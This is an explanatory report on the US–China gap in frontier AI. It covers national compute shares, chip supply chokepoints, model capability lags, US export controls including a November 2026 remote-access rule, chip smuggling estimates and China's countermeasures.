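# US and Chinese Leadership in AI: Unequal Capability, Government Responses and the Rules That May Spread

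## Who builds frontier AI and how wide the gap is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, using chips that only a handful of firms can make. Other governments must therefore use, buy and regulate systems built by foreign companies. The US government, and to a lesser degree China's, can influence who obtains the chips, who may use the strongest models and whose rules spread with them. The power this gives each country depends partly on the size of its lead, and the two leads are not equal.

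### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters rather than rules written by a programmer. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the material well. Further training turns the network into an assistant that answers questions, writes software or carries out longer tasks on its own. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute.

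In EU law, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can do many different tasks and go into many products. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, do that work. Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's capacity has reached 17.1 million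 H100-equivalents and has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

Training compute for the most notable models has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that if the trend held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

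Chips at that scale need buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest site as of November. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Sites this large cost tens of billions of dollars, which helps explain why universities now produce almost no notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025 to companies and one to academia.

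Skilled people are the remaining input. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. China leads in publications, citations and patent grants. It accounted for 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

### Who makes the chips

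One or two companies hold the whole market at some steps in making an AI chip. Analysts call these steps chokepoints because a government with authority over a supplier can cut others off.

American companies dominate AI chip design. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design chips. Designers use specialised software, mainly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, then makes almost every leading AI chip. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts TSMC's share of all advanced chips at about 90 percent. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but the dependence on Taiwan remains.

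TSMC in turn depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines it uses to print the finest circuits. These machines project a pattern onto a silicon wafer with light of very short wavelength. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as specialised stacks of memory next to the processor that feed it data. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, a step with its own capacity limit.

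None of these steps can expand quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that chip production had begun to limit the construction of AI data centres because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

China has chip designers, such as Huawei, Cambricon and Biren, but lacks equivalents for the rest of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on older manufacturing processes and short of usable memory, and expects its output to stay a small fraction of Nvidia's for years. Nvidia also has a mature programming platform, CUDA, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds the Chinese alternatives poorly documented and unstable. It concludes that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when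 they can get them.

### Three answers on national shares of compute

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how the world's AI compute is divided between countries, which put China's share at about 5, 10 or 15 percent. The methods measure different things. Suppose an American cloud company buys an Nvidia chip, installs it in Malaysia and rents it to a developer in Beijing. A count by owner assigns the chip to the American company, and a count by location assigns it to Malaysia. A catalogue of known computing clusters also lists it under Malaysia, but only if researchers have found the building. None of the methods assigns the chip to China, although a Chinese developer is using it.

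The lowest figure for China's share of computing power counts chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the cumulative total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Epoch AI took the volumes sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei and divided them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, with Google alone owning about a quarter of the world's total. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses computing power within the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

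For the middle figure, Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to trace where chips physically went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The highest figure comes from a catalogue of individual clusters, groups of chips that work as one machine. In May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the recorded performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The catalogue includes only what researchers can find and verify. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used these data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. China's share, however, could be too high or too low, because it also depends on how much American capacity the catalogue misses.

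| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners, end of 2025 | Chips by the company that bought them | 71% for the five largest owners | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, capacity rented abroad |
| Epoch AI, chip imports, since 2022 | Chips by the country they reached | 72% | About 10% | Who owns or uses the chips |
| Epoch AI, clusters, May 2025 | Known clusters by location | About 75% | 15% | Sites that nobody has found; growth since May 2025 |

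By rough arithmetic, smuggled chips account for much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, so the total is near 20 million and Chinese companies hold slightly more than 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Adding them raises the Chinese share to between 8 and 9 percent, though the estimate's uncertainty allows for anything from about 7 to 13 percent. The cluster figure also predates the largest American sites of 2025 and 2026, which explains part of the remaining difference.

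The location figure helps show which government can inspect a data centre or order it to close, and the ownership figure helps show which companies choose the customers. Both probably understate the compute Chinese developers can use, because they leave out capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that compute in two ways, by counting every chip China could have procured and by working out how much its models would need for training and service. H100-equivalents may also overstate China's compute, because they measure peak performance on paper and Huawei's chips may deliver less of it in practice. On any of these figures, the United States has at least five times as much compute as China.

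### Horinger and Colossus 2

Two data centres illustrate the difference. Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI considers it the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, although the New Carlisle site can draw more power.

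Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. Horinger thus has 7 percent of the American site's compute but 18 percent of its power and cost. Huawei needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money for each unit of computing power. Much of that difference comes from weaker chips, and extra buildings or cheaper electricity can only partly make up for it.

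The American site also grew much faster. Crews began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Crews began clearing land at Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the site passed one million H100-equivalents less than sixteen months later. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, when a new building with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips opens. That would be about 8 percent of the capacity it projects Colossus 2 will have a year earlier.

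These figures are estimates based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the compute figures were off by that much, too low for Horinger and too high for Colossus 2, Horinger would still have less than 15 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

Larger Chinese sites may follow. DeepSeek, whose low-cost models unsettled investors in American technology stocks in early 2025, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that cited unnamed sources (TechNode, 2026). Epoch AI assumes that each chip in Horinger's next building will provide a little under half the computing power of an H100. At that rate, DeepSeek's order would equal nearly 80,000 H100s, about the same as Horinger. DeepSeek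 intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plan to train models on them. The timetable depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between finished models is much smaller than the gap in compute. The usual measure is how many months earlier an American developer had a model of the same ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have followed an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months.

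Estimates from 2026 mostly fall inside that range but disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and saw the gap widening. In a later test, CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Z.ai, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute saw the gap narrowing. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, though its comparison covers cyber skills rather than general ability.

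By late November, the evidence again pointed to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It suggests that the lag could reach nine months if tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) slow Chinese developers further. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference arose because the index added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

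Measured by benchmark scores, the gap looks small. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with models from both countries trading first place on benchmarks. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 percent on LiveBench, a public set of tests, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores behind that figure as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

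These results conflict less than they seem to. Once the leading models answer most of a test's questions correctly, their scores are close together, and a model half a year behind can score two points below the leader. Harder or broader tests show larger differences, which is why one index shows a gap of 3 percent and another a gap of more than a quarter. A model can also lead one leaderboard but trail overall, as Kimi K3 did in July, when it topped a widely watched coding ranking while American models still led the combined indices.

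An estimate of the lag in months depends heavily on its date, because the lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model appears and then lengthens with every American release until the next Chinese one. It also depends on who does the testing. The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap when CAISI saw a growing one. But CAISI also runs private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and DeepSeek's model did worse on them than the company's own report suggested. Six to nine months is the most defensible estimate for late 2026, and the gap has closed only on particular benchmarks.

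American developers also release more models. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified for 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. The gap in training compute is wider than the gap in the number of models. American models generally use the most compute, but their developers no longer disclose the figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

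The Chinese field is broader. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. On that view, a setback at one Chinese company is weak evidence about the country's overall progress.

### Why a large compute gap leaves a small model gap

The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China, yet its models are only six to nine months ahead. Part of the explanation is how quickly the training compute of leading models grows. If it grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer seven months behind trains with a little under half as much compute as the leader. If compute were all that mattered, a sevenfold disadvantage would therefore mean a lag of only about 17 months. The actual lag is shorter still, so factors other than compute are needed to explain it.

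Companies split their chips among many uses, so a country's total is larger than what goes into any one training run. Google divides its stock between its own research, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, and Meta uses much of its stock to recommend posts. A Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one model can come closer to an American rival than the national figures suggest. Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia capacity from data centres elsewhere in Asia, which neither the ownership nor the location estimate counts as China's.

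Following also costs less than leading, because a developer that knows a method works can skip the experiments that failed. Many in the United States attribute most of the Chinese progress to distillation, though several leading Chinese developers deny that they depend on it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's model in a newsletter on AI research, finds it puzzling that American companies cannot pull away despite their large advantage in resources, but judges that distillation is not the major factor. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence points instead to growing expertise and to skill in fitting models to the hardware available in China. How much each of these contributes is unsettled. The answer matters for policy because tighter security at American companies would do a lot to prevent copying but very little to slow progress that comes from good engineering.

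A shortage of compute also hurts developers in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. They need chips to serve customers, run many experiments at once and keep to a release schedule. A developer can match last winter's leading American model on a test and still struggle to serve as many users. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

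### Everyone else

On most of these measures, China is further ahead of the next country than it is behind the United States. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG's research arm, while France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong produced one each. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart based on Epoch AI's model database, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, have only a marginal share of AI clusters.

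Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, the best-known developers outside the United States and China, both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless count France and Canada as having no frontier developer because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model that reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's quality or usefulness.

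Schwab and colleagues call such places AI middle powers. The term has no settled meaning in international relations, but here it means a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its regional role or its rules. The definition does not depend on wealth, so it includes Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil as well as the EU. All of them must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

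Some of them are trying to build up compute. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster catalogue lists plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American partners, and for one-gigawatt sites in India and France. Mistral would be a user of the French site. If these projects are finished, the figures on where compute is located will shift. The Indian and French plans rely on Nvidia chips, so the new capacity would still depend on an American supplier.

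## Control over chips and computing power

The American lead in compute gives Washington power over other countries only if it can decide who gets the chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments acquire such power. It argues that trade and finance run through networks in which a few hubs have most of the connections. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

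Chips are a good example of a chokepoint because Chinese developers have no equal substitute for Nvidia's processors, TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. Some of these companies are outside the United States, so Washington reaches them partly through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Such a chip stays under US law even after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). To control exports of lithography machines, Washington also needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments.

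Chips are harder to track than bank transfers, because each transfer sends a new message through SWIFT, whereas a chip leaves its maker once and can then change hands unseen. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found about 86,000, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Rented computing power is easier to monitor because a data centre's operator knows which customers are using its machines, and the newest American rule relies on that knowledge.

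### US controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS says it aims to deny China chips critical for military advantage. The controls also cover civilian companies. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes the best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so a ban on military buyers alone would not work.

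CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS's early limits relied too heavily on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after sale. BIS also underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. BIS tightened the rules the next month. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

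In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements for chip exports. The rule also covered the parameters of some advanced models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on individual chips changed direction too. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within US export limits, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth before Washington imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then discouraged purchases. On 8 December the Trump administration said it would let China buy the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for sale there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 has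 about the same computing power as an H100 and more than six times that of an H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that such sales make enforcement harder and help China develop better models.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home without bringing the chips into China.

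BIS addressed this with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement that followed a public dispute. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to protect relations with China.

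A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based in one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

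TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch put the figure at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. About 220 of Nvidia's B300s are enough, because each performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000.

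That is a small amount of compute by frontier standards, less than a tenth of one percent of Colossus 2. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to reach California's frontier-model threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new threshold is low enough to also cover customers who fine-tune models, train small ones or run finished ones for users.

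**Linked data centres.** BIS treats sites as a single system if they share resources and workloads, even if only digital links connect them, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several buildings. If an operator starts renting chips that are already in place to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator played no part in the original import. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

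**Customer checks.** Suppliers must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign intermediary rent the chips and train a model on its behalf.

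Exports of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and may add others. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. The exemption applies only to this five-country requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

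Some invented cases show how the two requirements fit together:

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H100s for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
| An American company imports them to its own Malaysian site for local customers | No, if the supplier reports monthly | Exemption for US-headquartered recipients |
| The American company then rents 1,000 of them to a Beijing developer | Yes | 15.8 million TPP is above the threshold |
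| A large German data centre rents 500 H100s to the same developer | No, under the new rule | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| The German operator rents out another 500 at a linked site | Yes | BIS adds the two sites together |

The rule exempts computing power used only to run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks posts on a social network or products in an online shop. Katten notes that this is inconsistent with the rule's introduction, which suggests that existing operators of such systems will need a licence after 90 days. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties, including import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

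### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not such an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the new rule.

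BIS's answer is to write the rule so that the licence attaches to the hardware, and to present the control as an extension of its existing limits on how buyers may use exported chips. That argument works best for new shipments. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and has not moved, because only the company's customer changes.

BIS also claims that some past rentals broke the law. Its controls of October 2023 covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads this to include chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the capacity. It invites companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims significant but contestable. Many observers had read the law differently, and as recently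 as April 2026 Epoch AI described offshore rental to Chinese customers as generally permitted.

According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS used the 2018 law to skip the usual notice-and-comment process. BIS could still change the threshold or the treatment of linked sites in response to comments.

### How many chips reach China illegally

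The new rule does not recover chips already smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of all China's compute. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

For the export side, Epoch AI added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggled volume, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

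For the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for purchases that bypass those sellers. This gave a median of 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged volume on the export side, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, provides little confirmation because it started from an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's market calculation uses some of the same CNAS assumptions.

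China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or being valued differently. But its size, on a route where investigators already suspected diversion, makes the higher estimates of smuggling more believable.

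Resellers of smuggled chips may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so export controls make each unit of computing power more expensive even for buyers who evade them.

### What Huawei can make instead

China's other option is to make its own chips, and the controls have had a clearer effect there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output in H100-equivalents would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. The assumptions most favourable to Huawei raise that figure only to 6 percent.

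The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's.

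Memory should become easier to obtain as Chinese factories expand, but each Chinese AI chip would still be weak. Without EUV machines, SMIC probably cannot get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030, and its circuits would remain about half as dense as TSMC's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

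These projections depend on Huawei's published plans and on assumptions about factories that do not yet exist. They also cover only Huawei, though Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for the same memory. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which often limits the speed of inference. By that measure, its output using Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Huawei also connects far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which may recover some of the lost performance, but even together these factors do not come close to closing a 25-fold gap.

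### China's counter-measures

China can also restrict supplies that chipmakers need. It holds about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). After the United States updated its chip export controls in December 2024, China quickly restricted critical minerals for US military users, according to *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, 2024).

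In 2025 China went further and cut off shipments of rare earths and magnets to the United States. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments. If he was right, China used its control of these materials to get American chip controls loosened, and those controls served partly as leverage in negotiations. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic for the United States, but that mineral reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

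China has also turned away some chips Washington was willing to sell. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another scaled-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, since the ban gave American officials an argument for offering them. Because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, Beijing was in effect willing to slow its own AI companies, at least for a time, to create a market for Huawei.

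### Taiwan

Neither government can replace Taiwan's chip factories soon. A confidential 2022 analysis for the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11 percent and Chinese output by 16 percent, according to New York Times figures cited in Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). Epoch AI, which traced chips through the two economies industry by industry, found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions. The estimates use different methods, but China is more exposed in both, perhaps because its factories build so many of the world's electronic goods.

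For frontier AI, however, a blockade of Taiwan would probably hurt the United States more than China. American chip designers depend on TSMC, while Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC. A blockade would therefore stop most of the growth in American compute but much less of the growth in Chinese production. New factories in Arizona and Texas help only a little. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* says current projects would give the United States about 10 percent of world chip output by 2030. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* adds that even chips made in America go to Taiwan for packaging.

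Some Taiwanese see China's need for their chips as a "silicon shield" that would keep it from attacking. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises a similar possibility about ASML's machines. Export controls may weaken the shield, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it would lose if production stopped. It would still lose the many ordinary chips that its factories use.

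### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitution

When BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, described them as a bet that allied governments and companies would eventually go along with them, and that American innovation would outpace China's efforts to replace American technology.

The bet on innovation has succeeded so far in hardware. American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without controls, because they spend more. But the controls have fairly directly limited Huawei's memory and SMIC's circuits, and McGuire makes this argument for keeping them. They have preserved a US lead in compute, but the US lead in models is much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up within the year, but they did not. Its broader argument has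 held up better. It says total compute matters beyond benchmark scores because it determines how widely a country can use AI.

Critics reply that controls give China a reason to build what it used to buy. Some evidence supports this. Compute shortages push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and their work on those chips could improve Huawei's software. But it is hard to know what China would have done without the controls. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing blocked them, which suggests that looser controls alone would not end the drive for substitutes. By then, however, Beijing had learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American supply. The controls have probably sped up China's effort to build substitutes, but they have also slowed its progress by denying it the best tools.

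The harm to partnerships is harder to measure and may matter more. Allied protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, but its replacement requires Singapore, Brazil and three other countries to obtain licences and exempts American companies that operate there. A Malaysian cloud company could reasonably see this exemption as favouring its American competitors. Malaysia has nevertheless moved towards cooperation and plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

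Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. The controls that limit Huawei most also depend on partners, since chipmaking machines come largely from the Netherlands and Japan, and most memory chips come from South Korea. If those governments stopped cooperating, Washington would lose more leverage than it could gain by policing rented chips in Southeast Asia.

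## Control over access to the strongest models

A government can cut off a foreign user much faster from a model than from a chip. Developers keep their strongest models on their own or rented servers. When a customer in Paris sends a request, the server checks the account, runs the model and returns an answer. The parameters never leave the data centre, so the developer can end access by refusing the next request. A chip installed in Malaysia keeps working whatever Washington decides, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once users have downloaded it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* similarly contrasts hosted models with software that people can copy and transfer.

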